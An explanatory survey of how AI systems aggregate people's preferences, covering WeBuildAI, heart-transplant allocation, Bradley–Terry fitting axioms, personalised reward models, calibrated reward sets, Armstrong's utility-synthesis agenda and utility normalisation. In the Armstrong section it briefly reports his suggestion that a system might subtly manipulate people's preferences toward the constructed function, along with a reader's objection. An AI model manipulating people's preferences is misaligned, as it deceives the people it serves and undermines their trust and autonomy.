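Length has no effect in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), where the people affected by an algorithm each build a model of their own views, and the models vote on their behalf. The researchers applied this to the matching algorithm of a service that transports donated food, where equity and efficiency can conflict. According to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), each person's model ranks the possible decisions, and the Borda count combines the rankings. That paper suggests a similar procedure for AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute.

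Doubling someone's weights doesn't change their ranking, so it can't give them more influence. But Ana's and Ben's favourites now tie, and adding an irrelevant option can break the tie. If we add (0.9, 0), which is worse than (1, 0) for both of them, Ana's favourite wins 3 points to 2. If we instead add (0, 2.6), a slightly worse copy of Ben's favourite, Ben's favourite wins 2.5 to 2 (tied options share their points). So the result depends on which options are included, whereas with weights it depended on the choice of length.

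Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* also reports that taking part in the design improved procedural fairness. These findings are good reasons for people to accept the system, but they are weaker evidence that it gives the right weight to people with a lot at stake, because the rankings don't record how much the outcome matters to each person.

### Heart transplants

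Earlier researchers studying organ allocation typically asked people which of two patients should come first, or which patient characteristics should matter most. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare results for the whole transplant system, then used a computer to find an allocation policy that produces the results people want.

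Each question shows two hypothetical sets of results. For example, one might offer 9.7 years of life gained per donor heart, and the other 10.4 but a lower transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas. The participant picks one or answers that the two are too close to call. The six outcomes are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The program tracks all the weight lists that are consistent with the answers so far, within a small margin for error. It takes a list near the middle of these and asks the participant to compare two sets of results that score equally under it but differ where the weights are most uncertain. Either answer rules out a large part of the remaining lists. After at most 30 such questions, the program moves to a second phase if it needs more precision. It works through a fine grid of candidate lists, asking the participant to sort small samples and discarding every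 candidate that the answers rule out. If the participant makes no mistakes, the final list is within 0.05 of the true one when both are scaled to Euclidean length 1.

The survey went to members of academic communities. The 26 people who completed it answered about 40 questions each, and another 22 gave up after an average of eight. More than half of those who finished had doctorates, so their weights can't be taken as those of the public or of patients waiting for a heart.

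To test the lists, the researchers asked each participant ten more random questions. The lists predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% if we exclude answers of "too close to call". Most of the errors were on near-ties. If we also forgive errors where the predicted difference in utility was at most 0.1, accuracy rises to 93.6%.

Half of the participants had also explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to language models along with the earlier answers. The best language-model method predicted 79.2% of this group's test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weights, a difference of four answers out of 130. This suggests that the weights left out little that these language models could use, though it doesn't show that weights are the better format.

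The researchers averaged the 26 lists and trained a policy to maximise the resulting score, using US transplant data from January to March 2019. They then simulated the rest of that year.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
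| Patients given a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Average miles travelled by a heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The current policy scored 66% of what the best allocation with perfect foresight would score, and the optimised policy scored 95%. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. Adding 0.2 to every policy's score would keep their order but raise the current policy from 66% to 76%. The individual outcomes are more informative, although the years of life gained are estimates from a statistical model.

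Zilberstein and colleagues describe averaging as maximising the participants' total welfare, and note that it requires a common normalisation, meaning that everyone's weights are scaled by the same rule. Their formula averages lists of Euclidean length 1, while the weights they report add up to 1. They call the two scales equivalent and use both because different parts of their algorithm need them. The scales are equivalent for one person, but averaging on each can give different answers about which option is better, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

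The choice probably makes little difference to the main result. The optimised policy does better than the current one on five of the six outcomes, so almost any way of weighting the participants would favour it. Length could matter more in choosing between the optimised policy and a simpler one that always gives the heart to the patient who would gain the most years. The simpler policy gains slightly more life per heart, 10.21 years, but gives transplants to only 60.8% of patients from disadvantaged areas. Only participants who care solely about years of life would prefer it. Relative to the average weight, participants disagreed most about hard-to-match patients, where the weights averaged only 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16.

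Averaging the lists compares the participants with one another, while the features determine how the patients competing for hearts are compared. A year of life counts the same whichever patient gains it, and the two separate transplant rates give extra importance to particular groups.

### When fitted weights overrule everyone

Developers often can't learn a separate list for each person, so they fit one list to everybody's comparisons. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested this approach against two conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option should get the higher score. And if some list of weights ranks every pair as the majority does, the fitted list should produce that ranking. They proved that standard Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both conditions, even when each person's ranking comes from a list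 of weights.

Four options are enough to show how this happens. If everyone compares every pair and always picks the option they prefer, the fitted weights are about 0.28 and −0.34.

| Option | Features | Utility for the 60% with weights (1, 1) | Utility for the 40% with weights (−1, 1) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.28 |
| C | (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
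| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone likes the second feature and prefers C to D, yet D gets the higher score. A and B each beat D in 60% of comparisons, although A has three times as much of the first feature as B. A weight on the first feature large enough to explain B's wins would therefore predict too many wins for A. The fit corrects this by giving a negative weight to the second feature, which A also has. The unanimous votes for C over D favor a positive weight, but C has so little of the second feature that they barely affect the fit.

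The theorem covers a broad class of convex loss functions, the penalties developers usually minimise when fitting scores. The problem comes from fitting one list of weights to many people's pooled choices. It doesn't arise when a network can give each option any score, because the resulting Borda count always ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it.

Averaging separate lists also respects unanimous preferences. If every person's weighted sum favours C over D, the total also favours C, whatever positive length each list has. Keeping one list per person therefore avoids the worst mistakes even if the lengths have no justification, but it can still go against a majority, as the example with gaps of 2 and 4 showed.

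Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions and still produces a single list of weights. It fills the ranking from the top, starting with the options that beat the most others by majority vote. It gives an option the next place only if some list of weights could produce the ranking so far without contradicting a unanimous preference.

This rule works only if some list of weights agrees with all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by allowing each option's score to differ from its weighted sum by a correction. They then find the smallest total correction that satisfies both conditions. If majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it but keep all the unanimous ones. The size of the correction indicates how badly the features fit people's preferences. They also report that more flexible formulas don't solve the problem,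 since other researchers have proved that polynomial rewards of limited degree can still fail both conditions.

Corrections exist only for options that people have already compared, so a chatbot can't use them to score new answers. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the weights alone rank incorrectly. The researchers tried it on rankings of statements that a language model wrote for groups of five people discussing a public question.

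| Preferences contradicted by the fitted weights | Standard Bradley–Terry fit | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The comparison favours the new method because the method directly penalises the errors that the researchers counted, and they counted them on the same data they used for fitting. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, the method could fit those particular rankings closely. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights would also contradict fewer people on new statements, which matters more for a chatbot.

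## A learned profile for each user

A list of weights only works if someone has chosen the features in advance, which is hard for a chatbot's answers because people often can't say why they prefer one answer to another. Researchers have therefore trained networks to learn how users differ without preset features. Each user gets a short list of numbers, called a profile or latent vector, and one shared reward model takes the profile and the answer as inputs.

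*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible benefit of a user profile with a question where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that can't tell users apart could always give the first answer, which disappoints the same 49% every time, or mix the two, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system with an accurate profile of each user could give everyone the answer they prefer.

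### Inferring a profile from a few picks

An early version of this idea is variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It works as follows:

1. A user chooses between answers in a few pairs, typically two to eight.
2. A language model turns each answer and its prompt into a list of numbers. A second network, the encoder, combines these lists with the user's picks and outputs a probability distribution over profiles z.
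3. The reward model takes a new answer and a profile drawn from that distribution, and outputs a score r(answer, z). The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the chance that this user picks one answer over the other.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

log P(picks | z) − λ × KL(q, p), averaged over draws of z,

where q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p is a standard distribution shared by everyone, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The second term discourages unusual profiles. In the experiments on text, λ was 0.0001 or zero, so it did almost nothing.

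A new user only has to answer a few questions, because the encoder can produce a profile without retraining. The system can choose the questions whose answers would reveal most about z. In simulated tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real people with conflicting preferences, so they simulated users. These are their results with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

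| Simulated users | Accuracy with one score for everyone | Accuracy with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups who disagree about cats and dogs | 63.3% | 100% |
| One user who wants helpful answers, one who wants honest ones | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four users, each with a different criterion | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The tests in the first two rows used only pairs on which the simulated users disagreed. A single score can match only one side on each pair, so it can't do much better than chance unless one side supplies more of the data. The results show that the encoder can detect large differences between users, but not that real users differ this much.

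### Why reward sizes differ between users

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards varied greatly in size between profiles. They say this happens because a pick shows only the order of the rewards, not their scale. For example, rewards of 100 and 50 explain a pick exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

That example only shows that the zero point is arbitrary, since the gap is 50 in both cases. The size of the gap is also arbitrary when a user always picks the same way, as with the Moral Machine voters whose answers fit a list of weights perfectly. In one of the experiments, simulated users guiding a robot through a maze always preferred positions closer to their goal, so the size of their rewards depends on details of the training, such as when it stops.

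This matters because the researchers wanted to train one robot controller for all users, and large differences in scale make that harder. It also prevents anyone from finding the situations where users disagree most by comparing their rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average chance that the option beats the others:

r′(a, z) = average over b of P(a beats b | z)

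Suppose Ana's rewards for three options are 0, 1 and 2, and Ben's are 0, 10 and 20. If we compare each option with the other two, Ana's rescaled rewards are 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81, and Ben's are 0.00, 0.50 and 1.00. Rescaling reduces the gap between Ben's best and worst options from ten times Ana's to 1.6 times.

This is a Borda count for one person, so it has the same problem as pooled fitting. It helps if the tenfold difference was an accident of training, but if Ben really cares ten times as much, the rescaling discards most of that information.

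To compare several ways of rescaling rewards, the researchers counted how often the robot reached the user's goal in the maze. Rescaling with average win chances worked best. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean worked very badly, perhaps because a mean can fall close to zero when the zero point is arbitrary. The test shows which rescaling helps training, but not whether one user's goal matters as much as another's.

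### Weightings of learned features

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler design that keeps the weighted sum from the previous section but uses a network to learn the features. The features are the same for everyone, and the weights are the user's profile. The network first learns both from the choices of many people, each labelled with an anonymous ID. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which is an easy statistical problem.

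The researchers also derive a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, some uncertainty remains however many picks each one makes, so for a fixed budget the bound is tightest with many raters making one pick each. But one pick gives little information about a rater's profile, so in practice a developer needs many raters and several picks from each.

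A test of the design used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten picks from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten picks. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each user didn't help either, which suggests that pooled training had not taught the model the features on which these users differed.

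*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each answer as a point in a space and gives each user an ideal point in the same space. Users tend to prefer the answer closer to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, for example 70% of one and 30% of another, so the system only has to learn the proportions for a new user.

The shared space doesn't necessarily provide a common unit, even though everyone's distances lie in it, because Chen and colleagues allow the function that turns distances into choice probabilities to differ between users. Two people at the same distance from an answer may therefore not care about it equally.

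### How much profiles help with real people

Researchers usually report accuracy both on new choices by people whose picks were in the training data and on choices by people the model has never seen, after a few picks from each. For example, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on only half of its users. It is hard to collect many picks from each of many people. One of the paper's two datasets has 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and the other has 40 people with about 3,750 picks each.

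The first of those datasets is PRISM, which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated answers from up to four chatbots on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. In a newer dataset, Community Alignment, about 15,000 people in five countries picked the best of four answers. Participants in both mostly chose their own topics, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes, so it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between the questions they asked.

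In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. To measure how much the personal part contributes, they set every deviation to zero after training and checked whether accuracy fell.

Learning a profile for each user did not measurably improve predictions of that user's choices. On 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the ready-made reward model it built on. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, within the noise, so the whole improvement came from learning what this population had in common. The same was true for the users with the most data. On PRISM, a profile fitted to one user predicted that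 user's choices no better than a profile fitted to somebody else.

Profiles didn't help with new users either. With five picks from each of 60 new people, adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Even with 50 picks each, it was no better than treating them like everyone else.

An earlier method called LoRe was less accurate than the ready-made model, at about 61%, although it fitted 99.5% of its training data. It had memorised people's picks instead of learning what they liked. LoRe's developers had reported higher accuracy, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the data preparation had affected those figures.

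Eldagla and colleagues also checked that their method could find personal differences when they existed. They created 60 simulated users who often wanted opposite things. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, while each user's own profile predicted 91%. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

So the method would probably have found large differences like those they planted, but it could have missed weaker ones. It also relied on fixed features from a reward model trained on pooled picks. Barreto and colleagues' experiment suggests that such features can leave out what people disagree about, so features learned with user IDs might do better.

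Profiles have improved accuracy by tens of percentage points for simulated users with opposed tastes, but the most careful comparison here found no measurable improvement for real people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge answers for particular users. Gemini 3 Flash, the best frontier model on the test, had below 76% accuracy in every domain. Models given no profile also beat chance, so not all of that accuracy comes from personalisation.

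### Multiplying one user's rewards by ten

Even a perfectly accurate set of profiles might be useless for comparing people, because multiplying all of Ben's rewards by ten leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, just as doubling his utilities did.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives an example with real ratings. The method starts with one shared reward model and fits a separate straight line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants:

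rating = slope × reward + offset

The slope is how many rating points the person adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset is their rating for an answer with zero reward. Because each person gave few ratings, the method pulls their slope and offset towards the average, especially when the estimates are uncertain.

These personal lines reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Accuracy at predicting which answer a person preferred stayed at 68.34%. Raj proves that this accuracy can't change when all the slopes are positive, because a rising straight line keeps any two answers in the same order.

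The slopes don't reliably provide the missing common unit, because a difference between them could mean two things. If Ben's slope is twice Ana's, he might care twice as much about the quality of answers, or he might just be more willing to use the ends of the slider. A system should keep the difference in the first case and remove it in the second, but the ratings don't show which case applies.

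Multiplying Ben's rewards does change the predicted probabilities, so his picks can show which multiplier fits best. But as with any Bradley–Terry scores, that multiplier depends on both how consistently he chooses and how much he cares.

### A set of reward functions that votes like the population

Many datasets don't record who made each choice, so no one can build user profiles from them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead learn a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the disagreement in the data. Each function's weight counts toward whichever answer it scores higher, and the weights add up to 1.

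Take a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂. Let p* be the share of people who prefer y₁, and let p̂ be the total weight of the functions that score y₁ higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of answers that the starting chatbot would give. If 70% of people prefer y₁, functions with about 70% of the weight should vote for it.

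This can represent disagreements that no single score can. For example, three equally weighted functions that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB exactly reproduce the two-thirds majorities in the voting cycle described earlier.

The main theorem is that some set of on the order of 1/ε reward functions is always enough for ε-pairwise calibration. To see why, suppose we copy the reward functions of k people chosen at random. If a share p of people prefers the first answer in a pair, the sample's expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible sample must do this well when its error is averaged across pairs, so 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. The number of functions needed doesn't depend on how many people or possible answers there are.

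The theorem guarantees that such a set exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, since nobody can observe people's reward functions directly. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt and with every share known exactly. In practice, they train one function at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones, and then readjust the weights.

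They tried this on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, though in one the annotators were reward models rather than people. Sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six functions.

This benchmark is fairly easy to beat. A single function has to predict a 100% share for one side, so its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.4² = 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60% share from the gap between two scores, but the benchmark doesn't include such predictions.

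Halpern and colleagues also worried that some functions in the set might represent extreme views. They prove that one can remove functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary without losing too much calibration. This guarantee is useful when people mostly agree, but it is of little use for their most contested dataset, where only 63% of annotators sided with the majority on average. Any function there disagrees with people at least 37% of the time, so no function could disagree three times as often as the best possible one, since that would be more than 100% of the time.

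### What the votes leave out

The functions don't represent real people or groups, because very different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose half of one population ranks the coast first, then the mountains, then the lake, and the other half has the reverse order. In a second population, half ranks the mountains first, then the coast, then the lake, and the other half has the reverse of that. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, but half the people in the first like the coast best and nobody in the second does. A set of functions copied from either population would be perfectly calibrated for both, so calibration can't show how many people would choose the coast if all three places were available.

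Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate chatbot on each function. A system could show users several of their answers, let users choose the chatbot they like, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. For Ana and Ben's holiday, a random draw would give each place a 50% chance. That may be fair, but it ignores who has more at stake, because the weights represent only numbers of people.

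*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harm this can do. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. If everyone picks the summary they prefer, the medium one beats each of the others by two to one, but its average value is 1, compared with 1.33 for the long or the short one. A calibrated set of functions can reproduce these votes exactly without recording that the first two groups value their favorite summary at 4.

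Shirali and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' rewards gives the same ranking of answers for every set of rewards consistent with the picks. Ranking answers by the worst-off user's reward doesn't, because it requires comparing reward levels across users, and picks don't determine those levels. A weighted sum requires only a common unit, which their model provides by assuming the same β for everyone.

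## One utility function per person, rescaled: Armstrong's proposal

A learned profile predicts which chatbot answers a user will like. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a research agenda for constructing a single utility function for each person that covers everything they care about. A powerful AI system could then use that function in situations nobody has faced before. He proposed constructing each person's function separately and leaving the problem of combining them for later.

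Armstrong looks for preferences in the way people think, not only in their behaviour, because any behaviour has too many explanations. If Ben always takes the stairs, he may like stairs and be good at getting what he likes, or he may hate stairs and be bad at avoiding them. Armstrong cites an earlier proof that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem.

### From partial preferences to one function

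When people imagine how things might go, they judge some outcomes better than others. Armstrong calls each such judgement a partial preference. It compares two situations that differ in one respect, as when Ben wishes he were rich rather than poor, or avoids an alley because someone might mug him. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly Ben holds it compared with his others. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these judgements as Ben's preferences is an assumption.

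The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect partial preferences, including those Ben would form if someone asked him a short hypothetical question. Long or leading questions are ruled out because they could create preferences he didn't have.
2. Connect his thoughts to the world. If the system has correctly identified the part of his thinking that stands for "rich", it should be able to use it to predict facts such as his bank balance.
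3. Group similar partial preferences and extend them to every situation. A fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft in general.
4. Combine his preferences about his own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, and use the result to raise or lower the weights of the others.
5. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

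where each u is one generalised preference and each w is its adjusted weight.

Suppose Ben can only reach a lake by plane. His wish to see it has a weight of 3 and his fear of flying has a weight of 4, so the total is −1 and he stays home. But he also wishes that fear didn't decide where he goes. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the fear, the total becomes +1 and the system books the flight. A weaker meta-preference might leave the decision unchanged.

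Armstrong makes an exception for some preferences about what kind of person to be. He suggests combining these with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest value, so that a large gain in one can't easily make up for the loss of another.

The procedure corrects factual mistakes. If Ben wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, his utility function contains the wish for happiness and respect, and the system steers him away from that person. The procedure doesn't correct morals, so a selfish or bigoted person gets a selfish or bigoted utility function.

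### Why the output is a utility function

A utility function is an odd format for real preferences, which are contradictory and incomplete, but Armstrong chose it for practical reasons. He thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of goals when an agent can modify itself, and easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another. He also expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future, and would rather start from an adequate function than let inconsistent preferences drift until they settle. One reader agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that a utility function was the right result.

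### Objections and replies

Much of the discussion was about whether anyone could carry out these steps. One reader values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Extending that preference to all possible situations would require solving a hard philosophical problem, and the reader didn't see how standard machine learning could do it. Armstrong replied that the difficulty lies in the second step, connecting thoughts to the world, and agreed that machine learning can't yet do this.

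*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions the whole design because it is mostly a list of parts that humans designed and can understand. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power beat systems built from such parts. The paper also suggests that much of the difficulty may be hidden in the first step, since the system must extract the mental model behind each preference as well as the preference itself. It raises stronger doubts about meta-preferences, because people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

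Another reader worried about people with terrible meta-preferences. If there are objective moral truths, a procedure that defers to each person's own views could miss them and waste most of the universe's resources. Armstrong said he would give more weight to ordinary preferences in such cases. He finds moral realism increasingly incoherent but would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it.

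People may also reject the result, many of them simply because a machine is telling them what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the function, and also raises the possibility of subtly manipulating their preferences towards it if that seems safe. A reader objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less, which seems right.

We also have no independent record of Ben's "true" utility function to check the result against. Armstrong accepts this, and says he is constructing the function, not discovering it. He argues that even a poor approximation would avoid the worst outcomes, because an intelligent system could see as easily as we can that people don't want, for example, to live in total isolation. He suggested trying the synthesis in toy environments, but the agenda includes no test on people. He put the chance that this route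 would lead to safe AI at 10% or a little more.

### Adding people together

In the post *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's function by some measure of intensity, adding the functions, and maximising the sum. His main worry is that many preferences are about how other people live. If 90 people would each gain 0.2 from ten others adopting the majority's religion, and the ten would each lose 1, then conversion would increase the sum, because the gains total 18 and the losses total 10.

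One remedy is to remove all preferences about other people. This would protect the ten, but it would also remove the wish that others have basic rights and most preferences about society and culture. The other is to remove only preferences for other people to suffer. Armstrong thinks a majority might agree to this, since people usually care more about running their own lives than about controlling others. He admits that wanting higher status is hard to separate from wanting others to have lower status. This remedy also might not protect the ten, because the majority may sincerely believe that conversion would be good for them.

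Armstrong doesn't specify how to measure intensity. The weights in Ben's function can't provide that measure, because they only compare his preferences with one another. Even a complete account of his mind in this format would need something extra to connect his scale to Ana's.

### Three ways to rescale

The usual way to make people's utilities comparable is to normalise them all by the same rule. Suppose option A is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and option B is worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben. The raw sum favours B by 10 to 1. If we set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, the two options tie.

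Adding an option C that nobody wants, worth 0 to Ana and −90 to Ben, stretches Ben's range from 10 points to 100. His rescaled utility for A rises from 0 to 0.9, while B stays at 1. A now beats B by 1.9 to 1, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about A or B.

| Rule | Rescaled utility of option x | A against B, two options | A against B, with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 0 to 1 | (u(x) − min) / (max − min) | 1 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
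| Equal variance | (u(x) − mean) / standard deviation | 0 to 0 | 2.01 to 0.11 |
| Fixed sum | (u(x) − min) / sum of (u(y) − min) over all options y | 1 to 1 | 1.47 to 0.53 |

All three rules cancel any multiplier on Ben's utilities, but their results depend on which options are on the menu. Someone who wants A can therefore help it win by proposing an option that Ben would hate.

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a rule that avoids the problem in this example. It sets each person's best option at 0, then scales their utilities so that they would lose 1 on average if someone chosen at random picked the option. Ana would lose 2 from B and Ben would lose 2 from A, so the options tie. Adding C makes no difference because nobody would pick it, but adding an option that becomes someone's favourite can change the result. If option D is worth 0 to Ana and 30 to Ben before rescaling, the total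 is −2 for A and −3.33 for B, so A beats B even if D later turns out to be unavailable.

### Is the change of winner a mistake?

The change may not be a mistake, because Ben's attitude to C is evidence of how strongly he prefers B to A. He would accept a 10% risk of C to get B instead of A, so the difference between A and B matters little to him compared with avoiding C.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) defend the 0-to-1 rule by arguing that if comparisons between people have to come from their preferences, evidence that someone strongly prefers A to B can only come from how A and B compare with other alternatives. Any method that uses such evidence must violate Arrow's independence condition.

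"Relative Utilitarianism" considers preferences over lotteries and weakens Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting strength of preference affect the group's ranking. It shows that exactly one rule satisfies the weakened conditions, which is to scale each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up. Other economists have since derived the same rule from different axioms. Its common unit is the difference in utility between a person's worst option and their best, so moving ten percentage points of probability from Ana's worst option to her best counts exactly as much as doing the same for Ben.

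Equal steps are easiest to defend when the list of options is broad and the same for every decision. With a short list, Ana's whole range might be the difference between two brands of tea, while Ben's includes losing his home.

### Hausman's argument

A fixed list of everything a person can conceive of would remove the dependence on the menu. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this version of the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare people's wellbeing if wellbeing is simply the satisfaction of preferences. He took this as a reason to reject that view of wellbeing.

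Armstrong's argument takes literally the idea that utility only represents a position in someone's preferences. From a ranking alone, we can tell whether Ana is at the top of her preferences, at the bottom or somewhere in between, but if she and Ben are both in between, we can't compare their positions. Counting the options above and below each of them doesn't help, because there is no single correct way to divide the world into options, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides.

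Cardinal utilities help only if they have an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise everyone is infinitely far from both ends. With limits, Hausman says, the two ends must be equal for everyone. When Ana and Ben each get the worst outcome they can conceive of, neither has any preference satisfied. Saying that Ben is still worse off would require some other measure of wellbeing, such as how much pain he feels, and this view of wellbeing doesn't allow one. So, without any appeal to fairness, the bottom is 0 and the top is 1 for both, and a person's wellbeing is how far up the scale they are.

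The results are hard to accept. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical lives. Ana's is halfway between the worst and best lives she has imagined, but Ben has imagined a paradise, so his is only an eighth of the way up his scale. The rule counts Ben as much worse off, although the only difference is his imagination. If bacteria have preferences, the rule also counts a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as equal to a human's. Hausman adds that few people's preferences are consistent enough to fit a scale with limits. He concludes that wellbeing can't be the satisfaction of preferences, because a theory of wellbeing has to support acceptable comparisons between people.

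The philosopher Ruth Weintraub replied in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996) that Hausman's arguments for the 0-to-1 rule fail. She also objected that if we must reject any theory that doesn't support acceptable comparisons, we would have to reject other plausible theories of the good too.

Hausman's conclusion is a problem for anyone who treats rescaled utilities as a measure of how well off people are, but less so for a designer who uses rescaling to divide influence among them.

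### Equal say and exaggeration

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons computer scientists give for rescaling. The most familiar is that rescaling gives people an equal say, because each person has one point of utility to spread over the options, much like having one vote. Without rescaling, choosing the option with the largest total utility favours whoever has the biggest numbers, and helping the worst off favours whoever has the smallest.

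Rescaling also limits exaggeration. When a system divides up goods by maximising raw utility, someone who reports enormous utilities for everything gets everything. Rescaling stops people from gaining by inflating all their numbers, but they can still misreport the gaps between options. If the options are A, B and C, Ben can claim that A is as bad for him as C. His rescaled utility for A then falls from 0.9 to 0, and A and B tie again.

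Another reason is convenience, since worst-case guarantees about total utility are hard to prove when utilities have no limit. Aziz shows that these guarantees also imply a result that doesn't depend on comparing people. Suppose an option achieves at least half the highest possible total of rescaled utilities. Then no other option gives everyone at least twice as much utility and someone more than twice as much. If one did, its total would be more than double, which contradicts the guarantee. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten doesn't affect this, because the ratios between them stay the same. The same reasoning works for any fraction, so the distortion bounds for chatbot training mean something even if we doubt the common unit. The reasoning does need a zero point for each person, since "twice as much" has no meaning without one.

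### How people want a helper to choose

Armstrong's weighted sum and relative utilitarianism both add utilities across people. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, tested whether people want a helper to do this. Participants imagined managing a hotel and chose one drink to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, with higher numbers meaning more enjoyment. In one table, each drink was the best choice under a different rule:

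| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Rule that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | Most equal |
| Second | 5 | 8 | Help the worst off |
| Third | 4 | 11 | Largest sum |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | Highest single utility |

Each participant saw 20 tables. The researchers fitted four weights, one for each rule, to each person's choices and recorded which rule had the largest weight. About 35 people in the United States took part in each of five versions of the task. In the last version, each participant was one of the guests but didn't know which.

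| Version | Help the worst off | Largest sum | Highest single utility | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot manager | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Robot serving friends | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot serving strangers | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Participant is one of the guests | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

Helping the worst off was the most common rule in every version. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, although participants who might be either guest seemed to treat the choice more like a gamble. To check the model, Gates and colleagues used average weights from half the participants and half the tables to predict the other half's choices on the remaining tables. The predictions were 60% to 73% accurate, compared with 25% by chance.

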